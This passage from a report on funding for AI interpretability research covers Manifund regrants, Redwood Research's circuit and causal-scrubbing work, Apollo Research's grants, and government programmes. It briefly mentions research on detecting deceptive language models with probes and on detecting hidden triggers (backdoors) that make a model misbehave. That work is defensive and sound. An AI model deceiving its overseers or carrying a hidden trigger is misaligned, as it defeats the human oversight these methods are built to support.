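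One of Nanda's first regrants went to Tom McGrath, a former DeepMind researcher who wanted $10,000 of computing to compare ways of training sparse autoencoders. McGrath planned to train a good set for GPT-2 small (about 124 million weights), then move on to models with roughly 1 billion and 8 billion weights. Nanda discussed the idea with him and encouraged him to apply. McGrath then posted a public proposal, *Train great open-source sparse autoencoders*, with his goals, his budget and the most likely reason for failure, that he might be unable to reproduce the major labs' results.

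Nanda offered McGrath $4,000, writing that new training methods were appearing quickly and few people were checking them or trying them in combination. He gave less than McGrath wanted because Google DeepMind hoped to release its own sparse autoencoders and the work might overlap. He also disclosed that he had mentored McGrath's collaborator, Joseph Bloom, and that his own team would benefit from the results. Austin Chen of Manifund approved the grant but was surprised that McGrath had not asked for a salary.

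A regrant needs one willing expert and a light check by the platform. It also comes with a better public explanation than most large grants, whose published descriptions are often two sentences long. But applicants may get only part of what they need. McGrath raised $4,025 in all, and another sparse autoencoder project on Manifund raised $8,500 of its $15,000 goal.

### What Nanda's regrants produced

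Nanda made two larger regrants for sparse autoencoders in 2024. The first was $55,000 for four to six months of independent research on improving them. It probably went to Glen Taggart, whose *ProLU* describes one such improvement and mentions a grant proposal that helped start the write-up.

In a standard sparse autoencoder, the strength of a feature is max(0, m + b), where m measures how well the model's activations match the feature and b is a number learned in training. A negative b keeps weak, noisy matches at zero, but it also makes every real match look weaker than it is. Taggart's rule returns m when m and m + b are both positive, and zero otherwise. If b is −2, a match of 1 gives zero under either rule, while a match of 5 gives 3 under the standard rule and 5 under Taggart's.

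Taggart found that the new rule gave a better trade-off between using few features and preserving the model's behaviour than two existing designs. The rule has no usable slope with respect to b, so Taggart had to invent one for training, which may have caused the improvement. In the comments, an OpenAI researcher wrote that a team there had been working on something very similar, and another reader pointed out that he had published almost the same function ten years earlier.

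Nanda mentioned ProLU when he explained the grant to McGrath, which came before the $55,000. If Taggart received the $55,000, ProLU helped to win that money and was not funded by it.

The other regrant, $11,000 to Lovis Heindrich, funded a project that built directly on the work at Northeastern. Heindrich planned to use sparse feature circuits to study safety-related features in Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. He looked at cybersecurity, bias, flattery and whether a question can be answered. The circuits were spread over many features, and a feature that worked on some examples often failed on others from the same subject.

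Heindrich therefore changed the project. He took three existing datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions and made two new ones, about equations and celebrities. He chose the features that did best on one dataset, tested them on the other four, and compared them with ordinary probes. Some features did better than the probes on particular pairs of datasets, while others did little better than chance. Heindrich reported on Manifund that none was reliably better than the probe on all the new data. A workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper in 2025.

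Heindrich found that the method had no consistent advantage over a baseline that needs much less compute, a useful result for an $11,000 grant. The finding covers only one abstract concept in one family of models. Still, with a small grant and no stake in the method, Heindrich had good reason to publish it.

Nanda also gave $16,047 for computing to four participants in MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers. They wanted to test a promising method on larger models before the deadline for ICLR, another major conference. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which controls where a network learns something. Normally, every training example can change every weight. With gradient routing, researchers choose which weights a given kind of text may change, so that knowledge of a dangerous subject, for example, collects in one part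 of the network. They can then remove that part.

In a progress report on Manifund, the team called the money "critical" for the results in the paper's first table. They also used it to learn where the method had problems on larger language models. A university grant that took five months from application to payment would have arrived long after the deadline. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) have since developed the idea further in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, putting dangerous knowledge into modules that a developer can switch on or off. Alex Cloud, now at Anthropic, is a co-author.

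Interpretability has been a minor part of Nanda's regranting. The donations listed on his Manifund page total $587,394. About $124,000 of that, or a fifth, went to projects whose titles mention interpretability, sparse autoencoders or the standard software for studying them. His largest regrant was $200,000 for Forethought, which researches how society could handle the arrival of superintelligent AI.

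The share is smaller still for the programme as a whole. In the cycle that began in April 2025, regrantors made 146 grants worth $2.0 million, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. Again judging by grant titles, I estimate that about $35,000 of this, or less than 2 per cent, was for interpretability.

### First bets and their limits

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* presents the programme's best results. In July 2023, regrantors gave Neuronpedia $2,500, its first funding, and gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who had worked independently for six months, to continue for another six. Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind use Neuronpedia, which started as a game and became a website for exploring the features inside models. Bloom released SAELens, a widely used software library for training and studying sparse autoencoders, and later became head of model transparency at the UK AI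 Security Institute.

A month later, four regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses a branch of statistics called singular learning theory to study how training shapes a model. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. Manifund calculates that its share would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million if it had been an investment, more than the regranting programme's total budget of $5.2 million.

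Comparing regrants to investments is misleading. Regrantors own nothing in Timaeus, and a later grant of $160 million shows that another funder was impressed but is not a research result. Manifund was also raising money and could choose its examples from several hundred regrants. The cases do show that small funders can find people before they have an organisation or a record that a large foundation could assess. Nobody has published how often such grants fail.

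Small budgets also limit which models researchers can study. In *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom asked for at least $6,400 to finish a study of sparse autoencoder features that tend to activate together. They budgeted $3,000 per person for one month of work, but only $50 per person per week for computing. At the $1.19 an hour they expected to pay, each person's weekly $50 buys about 42 hours on a single graphics processor. This is enough for GPT-2 small and some of the smaller open-weight models, but not for the largest.

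Projects also run longer than their funding. Heindrich worked full time for three months and then part time for another five. He spent the entire $11,000 regrant on his own salary, including $3,000 originally meant for computing and travel, because Philip Torr's university research group paid for both. The group provided much of what an independent researcher lacks.

Some researchers live on a series of small grants. A programmer known as thebes writes free tools for steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. thebes completed a $5,000 grant and received $10,000 in computing credits, then received three regrants worth about $21,000 in November 2025 (Manifund's *Fund thebes model tinkering*). Each payment requires a new application or a new donor, and none covers a year of a postdoctoral researcher's salary.

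Reporting depends largely on the recipient. Heindrich explained what had changed, what he found and how he spent the money. When a small donor asked McGrath for news about his project, the page showed no reply. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, by 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund had not published a payout report for a long time. Its managers described some grants they had narrowly accepted or rejected, but the fund fictionalised these examples to protect the applicants, so nobody can follow up on the results.

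### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, reported that the fund had made over 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million across all subjects. The average grant was about $43,000, and Bau's May 2024 grant was about 25 times that.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed mainly for reasons other than money. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that its managers had other work they considered more valuable, and that several other funders now made small grants for AI safety. Grants to individuals and companies also created more legal risk for the charity behind the fund than ordinary grants to nonprofits, and they took up a disproportionate amount of time. They included some of the grants Parikh was most excited about, but over the years he had begun to rule some of them out.

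The managers decided to distribute up to three quarters of the remaining money themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new programme in which several donors share evaluators. Lightcone Commons expected to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round. The last quarter goes to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched with a seed grant of about $1 million. That would put the total being divided at around $4 million.

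The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, while the old one relied mostly on people who made grants alongside their main jobs. It accepts applications at any time, including from individuals. It expects most grants to be below $150,000 and none to exceed about $1 million. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports, the first due before the end of 2026. It has not yet committed to a response time and has warned applicants that decisions will be slower at first. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* treats the successor as a new fund with a new team, to which Giving What We Can's evaluation of the old fund does not apply.

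## Core funding for nonprofits: Redwood Research and Apollo Research

Most grants to professors and independent researchers paid for work the funder had described in advance. Open Philanthropy gave larger and more flexible grants to two AI safety nonprofits, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Both did other work alongside interpretability research, so it is hard to tell how much of their funding went to interpretability.

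### Redwood's grants

Redwood began work in 2021 and is based in Berkeley, California. Open Philanthropy gave it general support in three stages.

| Date | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | $9,420,000 | Four grants |
| August 2022 | $10,700,000 | 18 months |
| June 2023 | $5,300,000 | No published term |

The total of $25,420,000 is almost seven times the $3.77 million in named interpretability grants counted so far. Interpretability does not appear in any of the three descriptions. In 2022, for example, Open Philanthropy described Redwood only as a research institution focused on aligning advanced AI with human interests. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2021 grants, also ran that year's call for alignment proposals, which had a separate heading for interpretability.

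The Survival and Flourishing Fund also made a grant to Redwood in its first round of 2022, with money from Jaan Tallinn (Longterm Wiki). ProPublica's summary of Redwood's tax filings, *Redwood Research Group Inc*, lists $35.3 million in contributions from 2021 to 2023, which is $9.9 million more than Open Philanthropy's general support. The summary does not identify the donors.

### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

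In one project, Redwood researchers tried to explain a complete piece of behaviour in a real language model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It should answer "Mary", because John is the one giving. The researchers used 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the model scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The right name scored 3.56 higher on average, and the researchers used this difference to measure how well the model did the task.

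GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head copies information from some earlier words to the current one. If a researcher swaps a head's activations in the ordinary way, as in the Eiffel Tower experiment, the change spreads to every later head, so she can't tell whether the first head affects the answer directly or through another head.

Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which swaps the activations only on the direct route from one head to a chosen target. They took the replacement activations from the same sentence with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about which name occurs twice. They first looked for heads that directly affect the final scores, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the beginning of the model.

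They found a circuit of 26 heads. Near the end, three "name mover" heads attend to the names and copy one of them into the answer. Four earlier heads turn the name movers' attention away from John, mainly by passing on the position of the first "John" and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. They get the position from still earlier heads that detect the repetition. In effect, the model finds the repeated name and gives the other one.

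Wang and colleagues also checked that the name movers copy names. They calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring words in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

Two other heads push against the right answer. The researchers guessed that this makes the model less confident and so reduces the penalty when it is wrong. When they disabled all three name movers, the difference in scores fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over the job. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit and suggested that the model had learned to have spares because its training randomly switched off parts of it.

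### Testing the circuit

For the first test, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average. The circuit alone kept 87 per cent of the original difference in scores. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov later judged their circuits by a similar measure of faithfulness. But a smaller circuit without the backup heads and the two opposing heads came closer to the full model, so a good score on this test doesn't mean that a circuit is complete.

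To test completeness, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, both should get worse by about the same amount. They did when the researchers removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when the researchers searched for the removals that would produce the largest gap, they found one of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original difference. The model probably has other ways of doing the task that the researchers missed.

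They also checked the circuit for unnecessary heads. Each head affected the result by at least 1 per cent once they had removed a suitable set of other heads.

If the model finds the right name by ignoring the repeated one, as the explanation holds, it should have trouble when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives anything away. The model then wrongly predicted "John" in 23 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

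They did not explain the feed-forward layers, although disabling all but the first made the model unable to do the task. Still, the circuit is the kind of result Olah had asked for in the 2021 call, a fairly rigorous account of one small part of a standard model.

### Causal scrubbing

Wang and colleagues had designed their tests for a particular kind of explanation. A larger group at Redwood Research wanted a more general test that could score almost any explanation of a network with a single number. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes the test they developed.

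Suppose a small network receives three numbers and has to determine whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher believes component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component C does nothing useful. The network now receives 5, 6 and 7. If she is right about A, it shouldn't matter whether A's activation comes from this input or from 8, 0 and 4, because the first number is greater than 3 in both. If she is right about C, its activation can come from any input.

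Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, choosing replacement inputs at random and working back from the output. The score is the share of the model's performance that survives. A perfect explanation would score 100 per cent, and zero is set by the performance when the right answers are randomly shuffled. Vague explanations can score well because they allow few swaps. More detailed explanations allow more swaps, which makes mistakes easier to detect.

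The group tried this on a small model that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. They believed two heads check whether the string has as many opening as closing brackets and starts with an opening one, and a third checks whether any bracket closes before it opens. They then added details about where these heads get their information. The explanation recovered 88 per cent of performance with details for the first two heads, 84 per cent with details for the third, and only 72 per cent with all the details together.

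Another test concerned induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, these heads lead the model to predict "B". The simple account of how they work recovered 35 per cent of performance in a two-layer model. The group then revised the account so that the heads could match three consecutive words instead of one and some information could travel by other routes. The revised account recovered 86 per cent.

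A high score can still be misleading. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. It can also score an explanation too highly when the explanation leaves out parts that work against the behaviour, such as the two opposing heads in the name circuit. In the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the explanation.

### Redwood's verdict on its own work

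The group initially expected causal scrubbing to be a big part of Redwood's future interpretability research. A few months later, one of the researchers commented on the post that he no longer knew how to interpret the scores. An explanation that recovers half of a model's performance might be mostly right with a few details missing, or it might be useless for making an AI system safe.

Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive and a co-author of both projects, was later harsher in the same discussion. He considered the negative results causal scrubbing's main contribution and said they had led Redwood to abandon interpretability within months. The name circuit had also scored poorly. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of anything in a model larger than a toy. "I wish we'd never bothered with trying to produce faithful explanations," he wrote. Someone pointed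 out in reply that the method had worked well on some very small models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, now Redwood's chief scientist, describe how they lost confidence in mechanistic interpretability research. In December 2022, during a week's break in a training programme Redwood was running on the subject, Shlegeris wondered whether the research made sense. He and Greenblatt had hoped to explain when a model writes "is" and when it writes "was", but had not managed to. They also felt that earlier papers had given them an exaggerated idea of how much researchers understood.

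They then listed problems that might require access to a model's internals. For most of these, the sensible first project didn't involve a detailed explanation that people could understand. In one project on detecting hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, simple methods did better than the sophisticated ones they had tried first. During 2023, Redwood moved from explaining how models work to developing safety methods that it could judge by practical results.

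Shlegeris and Greenblatt were criticising their own work, which makes their account more credible than a similar one from a rival. They also applied a very demanding standard. An explanation that recovers 86 per cent of one behaviour in a two-layer model is real progress, even if nobody could use it to certify a system as safe. Shlegeris now thinks interpretability research may still be worthwhile, though not for the original reasons.

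Several Redwood researchers stayed in the field. By January 2025, Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the name circuit, was at Google DeepMind. Adrià Garriga-Alonso was at FAR.AI and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill was at Apollo; both had worked on causal scrubbing. All three co-authored the review by Sharkey and colleagues. Redwood's general support therefore also paid for some of their experience, a benefit that a list of the organisation's papers would not show.

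### What the work may have cost

Redwood listed three main activities in its 2022 tax filing: research, running Constellation, an office it shared with other organisations, and preparing a machine learning course. The research covered interpretability and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model fail and train it on them. Intellispect, a website that republishes such filings, lists Redwood's costs by type, such as salaries and rent. These figures don't show how much Redwood spent on interpretability, but they can be used to estimate a rough range for 2022.

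| Basis of the estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Everything Redwood spent | $12.8 million |
| Staff and information technology, without the chief operating officer and the head of Constellation | $6.4 million |
| Half the pay of five people who worked on causal scrubbing | $0.7 million |

The first figure is certainly too high because it includes an office for other organisations. The second is a more reasonable upper estimate. It still includes adversarial training and the course, but leaves out rent and contractors, some of whom may have worked on interpretability.

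*Causal Scrubbing* has eight authors. The lowest figure is based on the 2022 pay of four of them and of Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the paper. Together, these five people earned $1,348,035. I assumed they spent half their time on interpretability, though two of them also had an organisation to run. The true cost is probably higher, because this figure leaves out the other four authors, most of the people who worked on the name circuit, and all the computing.

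Some of the work continued into 2023, when Redwood spent $3.3 million on salaries. If half of that went to interpretability, the upper estimate rises to about $8 million. Redwood would then have spent between 3 and 32 per cent of Open Philanthropy's $25.42 million on interpretability, assuming no other funder paid for that work. Because this range is so wide, the totals for named and mixed grants exclude the general support.

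The dates also make it hard to match the grants to the research. Wang and colleagues posted their paper less than three months after the August 2022 award, so the 2021 grants probably paid for much of the work. The $5.3 million arrived in June 2023, after Redwood had lost confidence in this kind of research. Anyone who counted Redwood as an interpretability organisation because of its 2022 papers would therefore include $5.3 million that probably funded very little interpretability research.

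### Apollo's grants

Marius Hobbhahn started Apollo in 2023, after doing independent research on a stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund. That June, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,535,480 for startup costs. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* describes plans for research on evaluating AI models, "with a focus on interpretability and detecting whether models are deceptive", and some work on AI governance.

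Open Philanthropy gave Apollo a second grant in May 2024, of $2,178,700 for general support. It now described Apollo as an organisation that develops evaluations, and listed interpretability as one of three activities, alongside capability testing and governance. By December, Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) called Apollo simply an "evaluation organization". Within 18 months, interpretability had gone from the centre of the description to one part of a larger programme.

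The two awards total $3,714,180, and both count as general support. The first award's description emphasises interpretability, but the money was for starting an organisation, and Open Philanthropy did not reserve any of it for a particular kind of research.

Donors on Manifund gave Apollo another $339,409, most of it in two donations of $200,000 and $100,000. The Manifund project's title mentions both interpretability and tests of model behaviour, so the whole amount counts as a mixed grant. By mid-2023, Apollo had also received about $500,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from smaller funders.

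Apollo Research told its Manifund donors why it needed more money. Each employee cost about $200,000 a year, including computing, pensions, insurance, travel, visas and office space, so the Manifund donations paid for about 1.7 years of one person's work. Apollo wanted to fill three posts that its larger funders had not covered. It had found that some donors assumed someone else had already filled the gap, while others gave less because they expected other donors to give more.

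### Taking the weights apart

Apollo's main interpretability project in 2024 was a new method called sparse parameter decomposition. Even when sparse autoencoders find good features, researchers don't know how the weights compute them. Apollo wanted to divide the weights themselves into simple parts, each responsible for one thing the network does.

A tiny invented network shows the idea. It has two inputs, two outputs and four weights, which form this matrix (the semicolon separates the rows):

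W = [3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

The first part responds to the sum of the two inputs and the second to their difference. If both inputs are 1, the first part gives (4, 4) and the second gives nothing. If the inputs are 1 and −1, the first part gives nothing and the second gives (2, −2). In each case, one part produces the network's entire output. A researcher who examined the weights one at a time would miss this, because the 3 in the top left corner is the sum of a 2 from the first part and a 1 from the second.

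There are endless ways to write a matrix as a sum. For example, one part could hold the first column and another the second, but then both parts would be needed to explain either input. Apollo's method searches for the parts that together give the shortest description of how the network turns inputs into outputs. It is designed to find a small number of parts, each as simple as possible.

By the end of 2024, Apollo had spent six months on the method and had encouraging results in toy models its researchers had designed to test it, but it was not yet clear whether the method would work on a language model. Apollo argued that this kind of research needed an organization outside the frontier labs to pursue it, since most work in the field followed directions the companies were also pursuing. It hoped to become that organization and was looking for a large funder.

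Apollo was also training probes and testing other white-box methods, which use a model's weights or activations, to see whether they could detect deception by language models. In early results, the probes were useful as one safeguard among several but too unreliable to use alone. A large philanthropic donor had also commissioned Apollo to propose a funding programme for mechanistic interpretability. Lee Sharkey, who led Apollo's interpretability team, wrote the review of open problems with other researchers as a survey for this proposal. Six of the review's listed authors were at Apollo.

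### Why Apollo's money is even harder to divide

Redwood could probably estimate what its interpretability research cost if it kept records of who worked on what. This would be harder for Apollo Research, because its interpretability work overlaps with its evaluations of AI models. Early on, Apollo told job applicants that it ultimately wanted to use interpretability tools in those evaluations. A researcher who trains a probe to detect lying and tests it during an evaluation is doing both kinds of work at once.

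The probe project could reasonably go under either heading. If Apollo had spent a third of Open Philanthropy's $3.7 million on weight decomposition and probes, and half of that third on probes, the choice of heading would move about $620,000, more than Bau's laboratory received in its first direct grant. These shares are invented, but dividing the actual spending would require the same choice.

Apollo also had mixed income in 2024, from contracts with governments and frontier AI companies and from donations by several foundations. Suppose a contract covers a model evaluator's salary, which frees a donation to pay an interpretability researcher. An accountant would record the donation as the source of the researcher's salary, but Apollo could afford that salary only because of the contract.

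Apollo started under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and manages donations for a newer group. Its own foundation gained US nonprofit status in the last quarter of 2024, and Apollo planned to leave the sponsor the following quarter. It expected this to save money and give it more freedom in how it operated.

### Flexible money and public accounts

A new nonprofit has good reasons to prefer general support. Apollo Research told donors in 2023 that more than ten months of secure funding would make it easier to plan and to hire experienced people, who are often reluctant to join an organisation that may soon run out of money. It estimated that it could use $5 million to $7 million in its first year. Even with flexible grants, Apollo had only about nine months of funding at a time in the second half of 2024. Its leaders spent a lot of time fundraising, which left less for research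 and management, and they wanted recurring commitments of at least $1 million from each donor.

Flexible funding also let Redwood give up a line of research soon after its own tests turned out badly. With a grant restricted to interpretability, it would have had to ask the funder for a change of purpose or return the unspent money. That gives researchers a reason to continue with a method they no longer believe in, or at least to describe their next project as if it were the same one.

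These arguments concern how an organisation may spend its money, but they don't justify telling the public so little about the spending afterwards. Open Philanthropy described each of its general support grants to Redwood in two or three sentences. A researcher trying to find out how much support mechanistic interpretability was getting in 2022, or a donor looking for a neglected subject, could learn almost nothing from these descriptions.

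Open Philanthropy was much better informed because two of its people sat on Redwood's board. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, was a director until November 2023, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, was a director until August 2024 (ProPublica). They could follow Redwood's change of mind without waiting for a formal report. But their close ties to an organisation that Open Philanthropy was funding are a good reason to let outsiders check what the money achieved.

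A grantee with general support can still publish a rough annual breakdown by research area. An organisation could spend the money freely and report afterwards that, say, four of its ten researchers had worked mainly on interpretability. Overlapping projects such as Apollo's probes could be listed separately. This would take a few hours a year and would have narrowed the estimate for Redwood considerably.

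### Timaeus

Four Manifund regrantors helped start the nonprofit Timaeus with $143,000. Open Philanthropy later recommended two grants totalling $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses.

Timaeus uses singular learning theory, which applies to models in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Researchers can estimate how much the weights could change without making the model's predictions worse. If this estimate shifts suddenly during training, the network may have formed a new internal structure, which researchers can then examine. Timaeus uses this approach to study how structure develops during training, whereas Redwood and Apollo mostly studied fully trained networks.

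Open Philanthropy gave Timaeus $1,557,000 for operating expenses and described the aim as a better understanding of how training data and a model's architecture determine its behaviour in new situations. The count excludes this grant, like the money for Redwood, because operating expenses are a form of general support and Open Philanthropy did not call the work interpretability. The exclusion is probably too strict here, since Timaeus, unlike Redwood, has made the internal development of networks its main subject.

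## Government research programmes for explaining AI systems

The US government funded research on explaining AI systems before Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. DARPA, the defence research agency, ran a programme called Explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. The National Science Foundation (NSF) followed in 2023 with Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which Open Philanthropy partly funded. A White House plan of July 2025 then led to AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF developed together. Britain's AI Security Institute also makes grants. All these programmes have broader aims than interpretability, so it is hard to tell from the announced sums how much reached interpretability researchers.

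| Programme | Money announced | Money awarded | For interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | $0.8–2 million a year for each of 8–12 teams | 11 teams, one with a contract of close to $8 million | No split published |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | $10.9 million to 11 projects | No project names it in its title |
| AI Forge | $0.75–3 million or more per project | No awards announced by late October 2026 | None yet |
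| Alignment Project (UK) | £27 million | 60 projects in the first round | No split published |

### DARPA's idea of an explanation

David Gunning, who ran DARPA's Explainable AI programme, briefed possible applicants in August 2016. He expected 8 to 12 teams, each combining machine learning researchers with specialists in how people use computers, at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year per team (Gunning 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). DARPA eventually chose 11 teams, which at those rates would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years. This estimate assumes that every team stayed to the end and leaves out the cost of a separate psychology team and of the evaluations.

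Charles River Analytics, a company that led one of the teams, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million, the top of Gunning's range. That is more than twice the $3.77 million in named interpretability grants counted so far. But the contract paid for work on both machine learning and presenting explanations to users, so it is not a named interpretability grant.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, defines an explainable AI system as one that can give its users reasons for its decisions, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. The intended users include an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a system's recommendations to investigate, and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission.

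DARPA considered three ways of building such systems:

- **Deep explanation.** Researchers modify a neural network so that it learns features people can understand, or train a second network to produce explanations.
- **Interpretable models.** They use a kind of model whose structure is easier to follow, such as a list of rules or a model of causes and effects.
- **Model induction.** They treat the system as a black box, vary its inputs, and fit a simpler model to the outputs.

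Only some of this work is interpretability in the sense of examining a model's internal computation. Model induction, for example, can produce a useful summary of what a network does without examining its internals. Among the teams that did examine internals, Charles River's searched a network's internal representations for concepts that users had chosen, then included or removed those concepts to measure their effect on the output. This method resembles later work with probes and interventions.

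### Explaining a bicycle

A team led by the company Raytheon BBN, with researchers from MIT and elsewhere, built a system that answers questions about images. The team matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. The system can use the concepts matched to active neurons to produce a sentence such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". It can also highlight the relevant parts of the image, show similar examples from its training data, and give reasons for rejecting other answers.

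A small invented network shows what such a sentence can leave out. Suppose the network calculates its score for "bicycle" from three neurons:

score = 3 × wheels + 2 × handlebars + 4 × third neuron

The system outputs "bicycle" if the score is above 6. The third neuron responds to roads, but also to several unrelated things, so the researchers have not named it. In a photograph of a bicycle on a street, all three neurons have the value 1 and the score is 9. The system's explanation is that it detected wheels and handlebars, but those two features supplied only 5 of the 9 points, too few to produce that output.

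Now someone photographs the same bicycle in a living room. The third neuron does not activate, the score drops to 5, and the network fails to recognise the bicycle. A user who relied on the explanation would have expected the network to succeed.

A researcher trying to reverse engineer the network would start with everything that feeds into the bicycle score, whether or not it has a name. She would set the third neuron to zero in the street photograph, see the score fall from 9 to 5, and look for the kinds of pictures that activate it. She would also want to know how earlier layers detect a wheel. After weeks of work, she might be able to predict the mistake in the living room.

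A reverse-engineered account of the network would be of little use to an analyst with 300 photographs to sort in a morning. The analyst needs to know whether to trust the network's answer for each photograph, and a short explanation with the wheels highlighted may be enough. The two kinds of research therefore need different tests, one for whether an explanation helps users make decisions and another for whether a reverse-engineered account matches what the network computes.

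### Testing explanations on users

DARPA wanted experiments with people because it saw no automatic way to measure whether an explanation works. The Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation, with help from psychologists at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. Gunning and Aha describe a design in which users would perform a task under four conditions: using the new system with full explanations, with partial explanations, and with none, and using a leading system that could not produce explanations.

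Comparing the system with and without explanations isolates the effect of the explanations, since the underlying system stays the same. Comparing it with the leading system shows whether making it explainable has made it less accurate. Gunning and Aha thought this was a real danger, because the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were often the hardest to explain.

The evaluators planned to measure how satisfied users were with an explanation, how well they understood the system, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. These measures can give conflicting results. In the invented example, a user might give the sentence about wheels and handlebars top marks for clarity, then wrongly predict what the network will do with the living-room picture. A test of understanding would reveal this only if it included a picture of that kind.

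In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's leaders reported that users generally preferred decisions with explanations to decisions alone. The effect on performance was less consistent. Explanations helped when the task was hard enough for users to need them, and they were especially valuable when the AI was wrong. But explanations that took too much effort to understand could make performance worse.

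These findings are useful for designing systems that people have to supervise, but they don't establish whether an explanation is faithful to the network's computation. Redwood later tried to answer that question with its tests of circuits. A persuasive but incomplete explanation can improve a user's decisions in ordinary cases and still fail in an unusual one. DARPA also required the teams to deliver software, and XAITK, the website for the programme's toolkit, presents the results as tools for end users.

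### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's programme was closer to the concerns of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered about $20 million for research on making AI systems safe, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Among other subjects, it invited work on reverse engineering and interpreting the internal logic of trained models, to find unexpected behaviour that black-box testing would miss. Chris Olah had made almost the same argument in 2021.

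Open Philanthropy recommended giving the programme $5 million, which NSF would pass on to researchers. Good Ventures was also a partner and probably paid that $5 million.

In June 2024, NSF announced $10.9 million in awards. Cooper (2024) counted 11 projects in the announcement, an average of about $990,000 each. If all of Open Philanthropy's money went to these projects, it covered 46 per cent of their cost. The share could be lower, because the announcement came only five months after the second deadline and may not include every award from that round.

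None of the 11 titles mentions interpretability or the internals of a model. Most concern machine learning that controls something or makes a series of decisions. For example, one project deals with power systems under changing conditions, and another with safety in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. A third takes a theoretical approach to the safety of generative AI. Some of these researchers may still examine a network's activations, but NSF did not break down the funding by method in its announcement. The amount that clearly went to interpretability is therefore zero, and the programme adds nothing to the count of named or mixed grants.

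The partnership with NSF probably gave Open Philanthropy access to the agency's money and reviewers, and to professors who would never have seen a call for proposals on the Alignment Forum. In return, Open Philanthropy gave up much of its control over which subjects were funded. Reviewers who have to compare interpretability with the safe control of robots and power systems may well prefer the latter, because it has established mathematical methods and a clear test of success.

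### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated interpretability as a national security problem. In a passage quoted by the defence news site Breaking Defense, the plan states that technologists know in general how language models work but often cannot explain a specific output. This makes advanced AI hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake.

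The plan recommended that DARPA lead a technology programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness against attack, working with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models. It also called for "AI Hackathons" in which outside experts would look for weaknesses in AI systems. Researchers at IAPS, a think tank, welcomed the plan's recommendation to include interpretability in the government's next research strategy. None of these recommendations came with a budget. NSF was already funding the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared facility for inspecting large models, before the plan came out.

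AI Forge is the programme that DARPA was asked to lead. In January 2026 its organisers held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a report published in June, lists 15 research challenges, five of them under interpretability. But the report uses the word broadly:

- **Causes inside the model.** Researchers should identify the internal mechanisms behind a decision and predict how they will behave under stress.
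- **Failures after many steps.** They should trace what went wrong without access to the model's internals.
- **Automated explanations.** They should build systems that explain models to different kinds of users, and check that the explanations are true.
- **Agents.** They should explain why a system that plans and uses tools took a particular series of actions.
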